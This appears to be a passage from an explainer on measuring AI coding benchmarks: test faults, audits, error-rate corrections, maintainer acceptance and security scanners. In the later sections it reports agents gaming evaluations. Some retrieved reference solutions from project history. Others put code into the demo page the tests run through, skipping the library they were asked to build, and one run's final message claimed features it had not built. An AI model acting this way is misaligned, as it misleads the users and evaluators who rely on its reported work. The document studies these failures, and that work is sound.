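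After the repairs, Siddeeq and colleagues graded 1,890 stored programs with both the old and the new tests. The grade changed for 170 of them (9%), with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the errors had affected some models more than others, and the gap between the best and the worst model grew from 11.9 to 23.7 points.

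The comparison is somewhat biased against the old tests, because the models wrote these programs from the corrected descriptions. Some of the 87 programs may have failed the old tests only because the descriptions had changed since those tests were written.

### Writing a test for each suspicious answer

PatchDiff relied on people to decide whether a difference mattered. *TestJack* automates that decision too, with GPT-5.5 as the auditor. For each passing answer, an agent lists the requirements in the prompt and looks for one that the answer might violate. It then writes a test for that requirement, which must pass on the reference solution and fail on the model's answer. A second agent rejects the test if it checks for something the prompt doesn't require. If any test is accepted, TestJack counts the answer as wrong.

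The researchers ran this audit on 4,487 passing attempts by versions of Claude Opus, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Judged wrong | Score before | Score after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
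| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| Total | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

The total mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the answers judged wrong. The high rate there is striking because DeepSWE's developers wrote their tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of SWE-bench. The figures for Verified and Pro come from a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one SWE-bench Pro task, clearly wrong code passed the graded test. The task, from the music server Navidrome, is to record which image files belong to each album and store their paths in a new database column. The only graded test checks whether a scan of a folder finds `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 Sol's solution passed without creating the column. Some of Navidrome's existing tests would have failed with the message "no such column", but the benchmark doesn't run them.

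Writing tests after seeing the answers seems to help catch many more of the wrong ones. *TestJack* compares its results with those of SWE-ABS, which strengthens a benchmark's tests in advance. On three of the benchmarks, SWE-ABS caught only 9.9% of the answers that TestJack's full audit had judged wrong. But this comparison favours TestJack because it assumes that TestJack's own verdicts are correct.

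### An audit of 168 benchmarks

Automated auditors can also examine tasks instead of answers. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to check the prompts, tests and software environments of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in nine fields. The model flagged a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks overall and 14.1% of the tasks in the 24 coding benchmarks.

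People then checked a sample of 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. Separately, the auditor found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had repaired independently. An audit like this can help decide which tasks to read first, but its raw count of findings is not a reliable fault rate.

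For some benchmarks, the auditor also read records of agents' attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, removing every task with a major or minor fault raised the average score by 9.9 points. The top three agents kept their places, while the agent Warp rose from 11th to 4th. Removing only the tasks with major faults moved Warp from 11th to 15th. The agents ranked 4th to 15th were originally within about three points of each other, so a small change in the task set could reorder them.

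The higher scores don't prove that the tasks were faulty, because leaving out any group of hard tasks raises the average. Dropping a task removes its correct grades along with its wrong ones. OpenAI's audits of the SWE-bench family have the same limitation if readers use them only to drop tasks.

### An order for the checks

The builder can combine these methods, starting with the cheapest. Each check has an expected result, and anything else calls for a closer look:

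| Check | Expected result | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the reference solution several times | Pass | A broken environment, random failures, a reference that contradicts its tests | Whether the tests reject anything |
| 2. Run an empty answer | Fail | Tests that pass without any work | Weaknesses that only a real attempt exposes |
| 3. Run planted faults | Fail | Behaviour of the reference that no test checks | Requirements missing from the reference, and larger misunderstandings |
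| 4. Run several independently written correct answers | Pass | Overly strict tests and mistakes in the reference | Wrong programs that pass |
| 5. Read the disagreements by hand | A decision on each | Whether the test, prompt, reference or answer is at fault | Mistakes on which everything agrees |

For an agent benchmark, the empty answer is the unchanged project. The first two checks take little more than computing time, but passing them shows very little about how strong the tests are, since the two-test suite for `rounded_avg` would pass both.

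The third check can use a mutation tool, but small automatic edits rarely resemble realistic mistakes, such as leaving out one requirement or handling only the example in the prompt. The builder should also add a few of these mistakes by hand.

For the fourth check, the writers should see the prompt and the project but not the tests or the reference solution. Of the first four checks, only this one is likely to expose the error in the flipt task's test, which requires "is not one of" to work backwards. The reference solution has the same error, so it passes, and planted faults can't reveal an error that was already there. Three or four answers are enough to catch common alternatives, but not rare ones.

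The last step is to read the disagreements, which are planted faults that the tests missed, correct answers that they rejected and, once models have attempted the tasks, passing answers that behave differently from the reference. Code with a missed fault may behave the same as the original, and only someone who understands the code can tell. After changing any test, the builder should repeat the first four checks, because a test added to catch a planted fault may reject one of the correct answers.

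### Faults that automated auditors introduce

An auditor that uses the reference solution to confirm its tests can turn an arbitrary choice in that solution into a requirement. *TestJack* describes a DeepSWE task about a program that monitors websites. After two successful checks in a row, the program should report that a site has recovered. The reference solution resets its count of successes before sending the report, so the report gives the count as 0. All seven attempts that *TestJack* examined gave it as 2. The prompt allows either, but the auditor's new test accepted only 0.

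If the prompt doesn't state a requirement and most models ignore it, TestJack treats this as a fault in the prompt rather than in the answers. This rule worked here, but it can also make an audit miss a real fault that most models share.

Reusing tests can spread this kind of error. A cheaper version of TestJack audits a few answers per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the answers that the full audit had judged wrong, at 15.4% of the cost. But about half of the 1,863 answers it rejected had passed the full audit. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear prompts.

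An auditor can also miss faults when the reference solution lacks something the prompt requires. A valid test for that requirement fails on the reference, so TestJack discards the test.

PatchDiff, UTBoost's new tests and TestJack examine only answers that passed, so they can lower a score but never raise it, even when the benchmark rejected correct programs. A builder who uses such a tool should also have people read a sample of the failures, because some may be correct, like the 87 programs in CodeAssay that went from fail to pass.

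## Correcting a reported rate for the checker's mistakes

People can read a sample of the answers the checker passed and failed to find how often each verdict is wrong. The benchmark's builder can then estimate the true pass rate without regrading every answer by hand.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 600 are correct. If the tests pass 76% of the correct programs and 8.5% of the wrong ones, then 456 correct programs and 34 wrong ones pass. The reported score is 49%, although the true rate is 60%.

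To work backwards from the score, let q be the reported pass rate, p the true one, s the chance that correct code passes, and a the chance that wrong code passes. Then

q = ps + (1 − p)a

and solving for p gives

p = (q − a) / (s − a).

The score would be a if every answer were wrong and s if every answer were correct. The formula gives the reported score's distance from a as a fraction of the distance from a to s. In the example, (0.49 − 0.085)/(0.76 − 0.085) = 0.60, which matches the true rate of 60%.

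The formula comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave a correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. In their test, GPT-4.1-mini predicted which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, and human votes on 10% of the comparisons were used to estimate its error rates. The correction brought the estimated win rate closer to the true one for all six models tested, but the 95% intervals were still 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

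### What the formula assumes

The most important assumption is that s and a are the same for the answers in the hand-checked sample and the answers whose score the builder wants to correct. A new prompt template can break this assumption. If the template leads models to close files with `with` more often, a checker that looks for a literal `close` will reject more correct code, and the old value of s will be too high.

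The people who check the sample must also be right and use the same definition of "correct" as the published claim. Finally, s must differ from a, because a checker that passes correct and wrong code equally often gives the same score however often the model's code is correct.

If the error rates don't fit the data, the formula can give an impossible result, such as a negative pass rate when a is 8.5% and a weak model scores 5%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a result can mean the error rates came from a population unlike the one in the study. In a small sample, it can also happen by chance.

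The correction applies only to the overall rate. It can't identify which answers were graded wrongly, so it is no substitute for fixing a test known to be faulty.

### Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro

In May 2026 the startup Datacurve published error rates of this kind for SWE-bench Pro, along with a benchmark of its own, DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model judged whether each attempt had solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

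This wording suggests that 8.5% is a share of the wrong solutions and 24% a share of the correct ones, so that a = 0.085 and s = 0.76. The overall error rate would then have to lie between 8.5% and 24%, but VentureBeat reports that about a third of all verdicts were wrong, and elsewhere gives the error rate as 32%. If 8.5% and 24% are instead shares of all attempts, they add up to 32.5%, which is close to the reported rate.

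Datacurve describes the results on its website as "8% false positives and 25% false negatives", which doesn't settle which reading is correct. The second seems more likely, unless VentureBeat got its 32% by adding the two figures.

The difference matters for the correction. On the second reading, the builder subtracts the wrong passes from the score and adds the wrong failures, so a score of 50% becomes 50 − 8.5 + 24 = 65.5%. The values of s and a then depend on how many attempts in the audit passed. The table assumes that half did:

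| | Shares of wrong and correct solutions | Shares of all attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that correct code passes (s) | 76% | 63% |
| Chance that wrong code passes (a) | 8.5% | 25% |
| s − a | 0.675 | 0.39 |
| True rate for a score of 50% | 61.5% | 65.5% |

The two corrected scores are only four points apart, but the second reading describes a much weaker set of tests.

### How much the audit can support

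The 900 attempts are not independent, because each task accounts for 30 of them and a single overly strict test can wrongly fail most of a task's attempts. On the second reading, the audit found about 216 wrong failures, and eight bad tasks could have produced them all. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the 24% would be 1.4 points. If all the attempts at a task shared the same error, it would be 7.8 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 9% to 39%. The real uncertainty is somewhere between these two values.

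The judge's mistakes are harder to measure, because Datacurve's audit counted the tests as wrong whenever the judge disagreed with them. The same judge rarely disagreed with DeepSWE's tests, so it probably doesn't make random mistakes very often, but it may have missed faults that the tests also missed. The audit in *TestJack* searched each passing answer for a violated requirement and judged 43.5% of DeepSWE's passes to be wrong. Those passes make up about 20% of all attempts, compared with 0.3% in Datacurve's audit. The two audits covered different attempts and may have used different standards, but the gap is too large to be due to sampling. Either at least one of these AI auditors is unreliable on DeepSWE, or they disagree about what counts as solving a task.

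Datacurve also had an interest in the result, since it was launching a rival to the benchmark it criticised. It published DeepSWE's tasks, harness and all the agents' attempts, so others can check its work. (VentureBeat points out that Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, has a commercial interest too, because it sells evaluation services to the laboratories whose models it ranks.)

In *Auditing DeepSWE*, June Kim (2026) ran the reference solution for each of the 113 tasks through that task's tests. At first all 113 failed because Kim's machine lacked a plugin that the harness needs. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when run alone. Kim didn't establish whether the cause was a broken task, a test that fails at random or a change in the software environment. These failures don't necessarily contradict Datacurve's low error rates, since a random sample of 30 tasks would miss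 all four about 29% of the time.

In June, Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) fixed outdated software dependencies and removed tests that failed at random. Most scores moved by only a few points and the order at the top stayed the same, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. Epoch AI takes its DeepSWE results from Datacurve's leaderboard, so they are not an independent check on these scores.

Datacurve's figures are therefore good evidence that SWE-bench Pro's tests make many mistakes, but they are too uncertain to correct any particular model's score. The examples below use s = 0.76 and a = 0.085 only to show the arithmetic.

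### Gaps and rankings

If the checker has the same error rates for every model, it keeps the models in the right order but shrinks the gaps between them. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the constant part of the formula and leaves

reported gap = (s − a) × true gap.

When s − a = 0.675, a true lead of 10 points appears as 6.75 points, which is harder to distinguish from chance.

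Unequal error rates can reverse the order. Suppose that 60% of model A's answers and 55% of model B's are correct, but that B's style happens to suit the tests better:

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True pass rate | 60.0% | 55.0% | +5.0 |
| Chance that correct code passes | 70% | 80% | |
| Chance that wrong code passes | 8.5% | 8.5% | |
| Reported score | 45.4% | 47.8% | −2.4 |
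| Score corrected with s = 0.76 for both | 54.7% | 58.3% | −3.6 |

The last row shows that a shared correction makes the comparison worse, because dividing the reported gap by 0.675 also enlarges the error in it.

There are several reasons to expect the checker's error rates to differ between models. A model that remembers the original project's function names will pass tests that reject other correct solutions. A stronger model may also solve more of the long tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged these far more often than the short ones, so a larger share of the stronger model's correct solutions would be checked by faulty tests. Some models also copy more than others. In Datacurve's audit, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 retrieved the reference solution from the project's stored history in more than 12% of attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. If the claim is about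 solving problems independently, passes obtained this way are false acceptances, which here affect the Claude models but not the GPT models.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real reversal, on biology questions rather than code. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more of them correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B. But when an AI judge, Mistral Large, graded the answers, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (s − a was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen). Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, which made the wrong ranking look conclusive.

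Correcting each model with its own error rates gave a gap close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The formula divides by s − a, so when that difference is close to zero, it magnifies any uncertainty in the inputs.

Comparing s − a between models is useful but doesn't catch every problem. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no statistically clear difference in s − a between the two models. Their true scores were only 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

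### Why broken tasks don't set a ceiling

Models can pass broken tasks, so the number of broken tasks doesn't cap the score. The best model on SWE-bench Pro passed 587 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI's agent-assisted review judged 200 of the tasks broken, which leaves 531, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones (7.7% of the benchmark).

Tests that check too little explain only some of these passes. The review listed such tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks that were broken in some other way, such as by an overly strict test that its solution happened to satisfy.

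A perfect model would score s, since all its answers are correct and the checker passes a share s of correct answers. On the first reading of Datacurve's figures, that score would be 76%, but a model has already reached 80.3%, which the formula converts to a true pass rate of 106%. So either the 24% is not a share of correct solutions, or the error rates from those 30 tasks and ten configurations don't apply to the top model on the whole benchmark. Either way, readers can't use these error rates to work out how much room for improvement is left.

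### Why precision doesn't correct a misuse rate

For checkers that compare code with usage patterns, a different shortcut is to multiply the reported rate by the share of flagged answers that are real misuses. In Zhong and Wang's RobustAPI study, 68.81% of GPT-4's compilable answers departed from a pattern. The patterns came from ExampleCheck, and in a manual check of Stack Overflow answers that ExampleCheck had flagged, 72% were real misuses. The product, about 50%, would be the "true" misuse rate.

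This calculation leaves out the misuses that the checker missed, and counting them would raise the rate. It also assumes that the checker's precision stays the same from one population to another, although precision depends on how common misuse is.

ExampleCheck flagged about 31% of Stack Overflow answers. With a precision of 72%, it flagged about 22% of all answers rightly and 9% wrongly. Assume that it found 90% of the real misuses. Then about 25% of the answers contained misuse, and the tool raised a false alarm on about 12% of the rest. If a checker with the same error rates flagged 68.81% of GPT-4's answers, the correction formula, with misuse in place of correctness, would give

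(0.688 − 0.115) / (0.90 − 0.115) = 0.73.

The corrected rate is 73%, higher than the reported rate, and about 95% of the checker's flags would be right. The corrected rate would be 65% if the checker found every misuse and 98% if it found only 70% of them.

These figures show only that the same evidence can support raising or lowering the reported rate, depending on what one assumes about missed faults. They don't estimate GPT-4's real misuse rate. RobustAPI uses a different selection of patterns, and questions that people had already got wrong, so its false alarm rate could be much higher than 12%.

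Lee and colleagues show the problem with using precision in a simulation. They kept the true rate at 50% in the answers to be graded and varied it from 25% to 75% in the hand-checked sample. Rogan and Gladen's formula stayed accurate because it uses s and a. Methods that carried over the share of verdicts that were right, or the average difference between the checker's verdicts and the human ones, became biased as soon as the two rates differed. The correction from 50% to 65.5% above used the average difference, so it is safe only for answers with a mix of correct and wrong code similar to that in the hand-checked sample.

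### How many answers to label by hand

The uncertainty in a corrected score comes from three sources: the number of answers n that the checker graded, the number of hand-checked answers that turned out to be correct (c), and the number that turned out to be wrong (w). Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[ q(1 − q)/n + p² s(1 − s)/c + (1 − p)² a(1 − a)/w ] / (s − a)².

The square root is the standard error. Suppose the checker grades 800 answers, each to a different task, and people label a separate random sample from the same source. If the true pass rate is 61.5%, the intervals are:

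| Answers labelled by hand | Correction, s = 0.76 and a = 0.085 | Correction, s = 0.95 and a = 0.03 | Hand labels alone |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | ±16.3 points | ±7.1 | ±13.5 |
| 100 | ±12.1 | ±5.7 | ±9.5 |
| 200 | ±9.3 | ±4.8 | ±6.7 |
| 400 | ±7.5 | ±4.3 | ±4.8 |

With the weaker checker, correcting the 800 automatic grades is always worse than ignoring them and reporting the share of hand-labelled answers that were correct. With the better checker, correcting the grades using 100 labels gives a narrower interval than 200 labels alone. Labels beyond 200 help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 800 tasks.

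Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction beats hand-labelling alone, assuming both kinds of error are equally common. If half of the answers are correct, each error rate must be below about 15%, however many answers the checker grades. If 80% are correct, the limit is about 11%.

Builders can combine the hand labels with the checker's verdicts by using prediction-powered inference. This method can start from the hand-labelled result and adjust it if the checker passes a larger or smaller share of answers in the full set than in the sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Rogan and Gladen's formula. Fiedler explains that a refined version gives the checker less weight as s − a shrinks, so a poor checker has little effect on the result. The method needs a hand-labelled sample from every model in the comparison.

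A practical plan is to label about 50 random answers first, use them to estimate s and a, and then use the variance formula to decide how many more are worth labeling. The sample should include passes and failures, and each answer should come from a different task, since ten answers to each of 20 tasks may be little more informative than one answer to each. Even if no wrong answers in a small sample passed, a is probably not exactly zero. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each group before calculating the interval, so 0 out of 20 becomes 1 out of 22.

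Comparing two models takes more labels than scoring one. Even with the better checker and 200 labels per model, the interval around the gap between them is almost ±7 points if the errors are independent. Labelling both models' answers to the same tasks and analysing them in pairs can narrow the interval.

The published result should include the counts, so that readers can repeat the calculation. For an invented benchmark, it might read:

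The tests passed 400 of 800 answers (50%). Two programmers judged a separate random sample of 200 answers, one per task. The tests passed 93 of the 123 answers the programmers judged correct and 7 of the 77 they judged wrong. Corrected for these errors, the pass rate is 61.5% (95% interval 52% to 71%).

Here the hand labels alone also give 61.5%, with a narrower interval of 55% to 68%, so they make a better headline figure. The report should state that both intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks and hand-checked answers, but not for mistakes by the programmers. If the report compares models, Fiedler recommends that it also give s − a for each model, the difference between them with an interval, and whether the models shared a correction. When s − a is low or clearly differs between the models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the method that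 gives the most favourable result.

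## What a pass or a warning says about code quality

Correcting for a checker's mistakes gives a better estimate of how much code is correct, but readers usually want to know more than that. Articles about AI-written code often conflate four claims: that the code passes its tests, that it does what the user asked, that it is safe and reliable, and that the project's maintainers would accept it.

These claims can come apart even in a tiny program. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, ask models to build server applications, including a calculator that receives an expression such as "3 + 4 - 2" over the internet and returns the result. A model could write the central function in Python like this:

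```python
def compute(expression):
    return eval(expression)
```

`eval` runs any Python expression, so the function returns 5 and passes an ordinary test. It also does what the user asked. But it isn't safe, because an attacker can send Python code instead of a sum, and the server will run it. A maintainer who noticed this would reject the function, and might also reject a safe version, for instance because the project already has code that does the same job. The four claims therefore need different evidence:

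| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The code passes its tests | The test results |
| It does what the user asked | A comparison with the whole request, including parts that no test covers |
| It is safe and reliable | Attempts to attack the program or make it fail |
| The maintainers would accept it | Their decisions about the actual changes |

### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

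In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. Those are three of the benchmark's 12 projects and supply 95 of its 500 tasks. The patches, or proposed code changes, came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

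The maintainers reviewed the 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the human reference solutions, all of which the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted each one or requested changes, and gave a reason.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written reference solutions, so a rejection partly reflects the reviewer's taste or standards that have changed since the solutions were written. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which puts the reference solutions at 100%. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

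The five models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks on average. The maintainers accepted their patches on about 21% of tasks, or roughly 31% after the adjustment. METR estimates the remaining gap at 24.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7) and concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches.

The standard error doesn't account for uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches and has a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. Depending on where the true rate lies in that range, the gap could be about 18 to 30 points, which would still be large.

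The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches are evidence for different claims. Some patches had passed the tests but contained bugs or didn't fix the issue. Some fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but were poorly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. The maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of the failures had shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

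METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is weak because, among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

Some of the study's conditions favoured the models. METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and told the maintainers not to mind missing tests. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

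The main analysis also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This is doubtful because OpenAI found overly strict tests in the same benchmark. But in METR's small sample of failed patches, the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of 27 issues, and correcting for this changed little.

METR also acknowledges that it used one agent harness and part of one benchmark, that the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and that they may have recognised some of the reference solutions. The newest model dates from September 2025, so the acceptance rates don't describe current models. The gap is still good evidence that a pass rate can't substitute for an acceptance rate.

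### A perfect score without the requested library

An agent can also pass every test and leave out what the user requested, as happened in Ma and colleagues' table experiment. The agents had to move the table from one web framework, React, to another, Angular. The instructions called for reusable building blocks and ruled out one large demo. However, the tests reach the library through a demo page, because a component does nothing visible until a page displays it.

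The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot CLI with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5, three times each under three conditions. In the first, the agents had no access to the 222 tests. In the second, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. The instructions described the tests as a development aid and not the goal. In the third, the agents had the same access, but the instructions left out this description.

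Afterwards, the researchers checked whether four functions of the table (selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) actually ran from the library:

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs with a function missing from the library or unused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No access to the tests | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
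| Access, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries, and their scores were lower as a result. With the tests, almost every score was perfect or nearly so, but in seven of the 12 runs the agent had put at least one function directly into the demo page. The library's own version was either unused or absent. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library at all, yet the agent's final message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the finished parts. (The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them.)

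All three Claude libraries from the first condition came with unit tests and the file needed to publish the library as a package. None of the six Claude runs with access to the tests produced unit tests or a packaging file, including the four that kept every function in the library.

Eighteen runs of one task can't show how common this behaviour is. The behaviour also didn't occur in the condition most like an ordinary benchmark, where the agent never sees the tests, so the finding matters more for benchmarks that let agents run the grading tests and for companies that let an agent work until their own tests pass.

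A benchmark builder could prevent the problem by specifying the library's interface and supplying the demo page. The agent would then have to put the code in the library. Ma and colleagues did something similar when they graded the runs without access, writing a small demo for each finished library.

### A scanner's warning and a successful attack

Security needs separate checks, since ordinary tests rarely include an attack and maintainers can overlook a weakness. Many studies use a scanner, a static analyser with rules for code that often causes security problems. A scanner would probably warn about `eval` in the calculator. The warning means that the code matches a rule, which doesn't prove that someone can attack the program. If the program first rejects any input containing anything other than digits, spaces and arithmetic signs, the scanner may still warn about `eval` even though an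 attacker can no longer send commands.

An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. A successful attack shows that the weakness is real, but if the attack fails, a different one might still work. For example, the input `10**10**10` contains only digits and arithmetic signs, so it would get past the filter and make the server try to calculate a number with about ten billion digits.

BaxBench runs exploits against AI-written applications. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 web frameworks in six programming languages. Functional tests check that each application works, and security experts wrote exploits to test for an average of 3.3 kinds of weakness in each. In the 2025 results, OpenAI's o1 produced the most working applications, at 62%, but only 31% of its applications both worked and withstood the exploits. The smaller o3-mini had the highest share that did both, at 37%.

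Vero and colleagues also ran a commercial scanner, Snyk Code, on 237 working programs by o1. It missed 64 programs that the exploits had broken into, probably more than half of all those they broke into. It also flagged 25 programs that had withstood the exploits. On inspection, 16 of these were false alarms and seven were real weaknesses that the exploits had missed. (The other two concerned limits on the number of requests, which programmers often handle outside the application.)

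Recent BaxBench results cover only parts of the benchmark. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on 84 Python tasks in November 2026 (*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, 2026). On average, 65.9% of its applications worked and 38.9% both worked and withstood the attacks, so the attacks succeeded against 41% of the working applications.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs of 28 tasks each. Without added security guidance, 51 of 73 working solutions (70%) withstood the attacks. But in one of the runs, some of the "secure" solutions had apparently never been fully tested. For that run, the paper lists 17 solutions as correct and secure. It also lists five of the 28 as not assessed and 39% of the other 23, or nine, as insecure. That leaves at most 14 that were assessed and found secure, so at least three of the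 17 must be among the five not assessed.

### How often scanners are wrong about AI-written code

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared two scanners with human judgements of 1,080 Python samples from GPT-4o. Lunghi and colleagues compared scanner warnings with three independent security checks: BaxBench's exploits, the security tests of a benchmark called SecEvalPlus, and an AI judge's verdicts on RiskyPy, whose developers selected tasks on which a scanner had flagged a model's solution. These are the results for GPT-4o and, in the last three rows, for the working programs of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash:

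| Code and scanner | Basis for calling code insecure | Share of code that was insecure | Share of flagged code that was insecure | Share of insecure code that was flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o samples, CodeQL | Human reviewers | 39% | 67% | 34% |
| GPT-4o samples, Semgrep | Human reviewers | 39% | 52% | 54% |
| BaxBench, Semgrep and Bandit | Exploits | 41% | 39% | 32% |
| SecEvalPlus, Semgrep and Bandit | Security tests | 62% | 75% | 4% |
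| RiskyPy, Semgrep and Bandit | AI judge | 46% | 48% | 94% |

A warning is useful only if flagged code is insecure more often than code in general. On BaxBench, flagged code was no more likely to be insecure. On RiskyPy, the scanners flagged nearly all the insecure programs, but also most of the secure ones.

Semgrep classed 60% of the GPT-4o samples as secure and the human reviewers classed 61% as secure, but these totals agree only because Semgrep's errors nearly cancel out. The published rates imply that it missed about 190 insecure samples and flagged about 210 secure ones.

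The results were better in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), where a manual audit confirmed 82% of CodeQL's warnings about AI-written projects and 74% of Semgrep's. The audit started from the warnings, so it can't measure how many weaknesses the scanners missed. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), three static analysers each missed weaknesses in 12 to 19 of 44 samples.

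Scanners can rank models even if their totals are wrong, but only if their errors affect both sides equally. *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (2025) defends scanner rankings by citing an earlier comparison in which scanners found far fewer weaknesses than people did, but in similar proportions for two models. The rankings fail when one side has used a scanner to improve its code. Lunghi and colleagues tested several methods that use scanners this way on RiskyPy. The share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the independent judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two.

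Obeying a warning can also break a program. BaxBench applications must accept connections from outside their own container, or the tests can't reach them. Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. When the researchers passed the warning to the models during generation, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. Under this method, the share of DeepSeek's applications that the exploits broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but an attack always fails on an application that nobody can reach. The share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and withstood the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

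Human judgement isn't a perfect standard either. Two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, labelled 50 RiskyPy programs for Lunghi and colleagues and agreed on only 33 of them. One called 30 programs secure and the other 17. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed much more closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 compared with the engineers' 0.36, probably because they looked for one named weakness in each sample instead of judging whether the whole program was secure.

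### Seven questions about a reported rate

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the checker. In 2022, researchers at New York University reported that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote for 89 scenarios were vulnerable. They had written the scenarios to invite particular weaknesses, which is a good way to test whether a model avoids them but doesn't show how often they occur in everyday code. The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) nevertheless cites this study and two later ones as evidence that 40 to 45% of AI-generated code contains a known vulnerability.

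Readers can avoid this kind of mistake by asking the following questions, in this order:

1. How did the researchers select the tasks? Tasks that invite a mistake, or that people have already got wrong, give a higher failure rate than ordinary work. RobustAPI's 62% is an example.
2. What did the prompt disclose? A model can fail because the prompt left out a requirement or some necessary context.
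3. What is missing from the denominator? The security firm Endor Labs lists one agent with 62.6% working solutions and 17.3% secure ones. If a secure solution also has to work, the secure ones are 17% of all tasks but 28% of the working solutions.
4. What triggers a failure? It could be a failed test, a scanner's warning, a successful attack or a maintainer's rejection.
5. Who checked the checker? With error rates from similar code, a reader can correct the result using Rogan and Gladen's formula.
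6. How do people score under the same rule? METR's 68% changed the meaning of every other number in its study.
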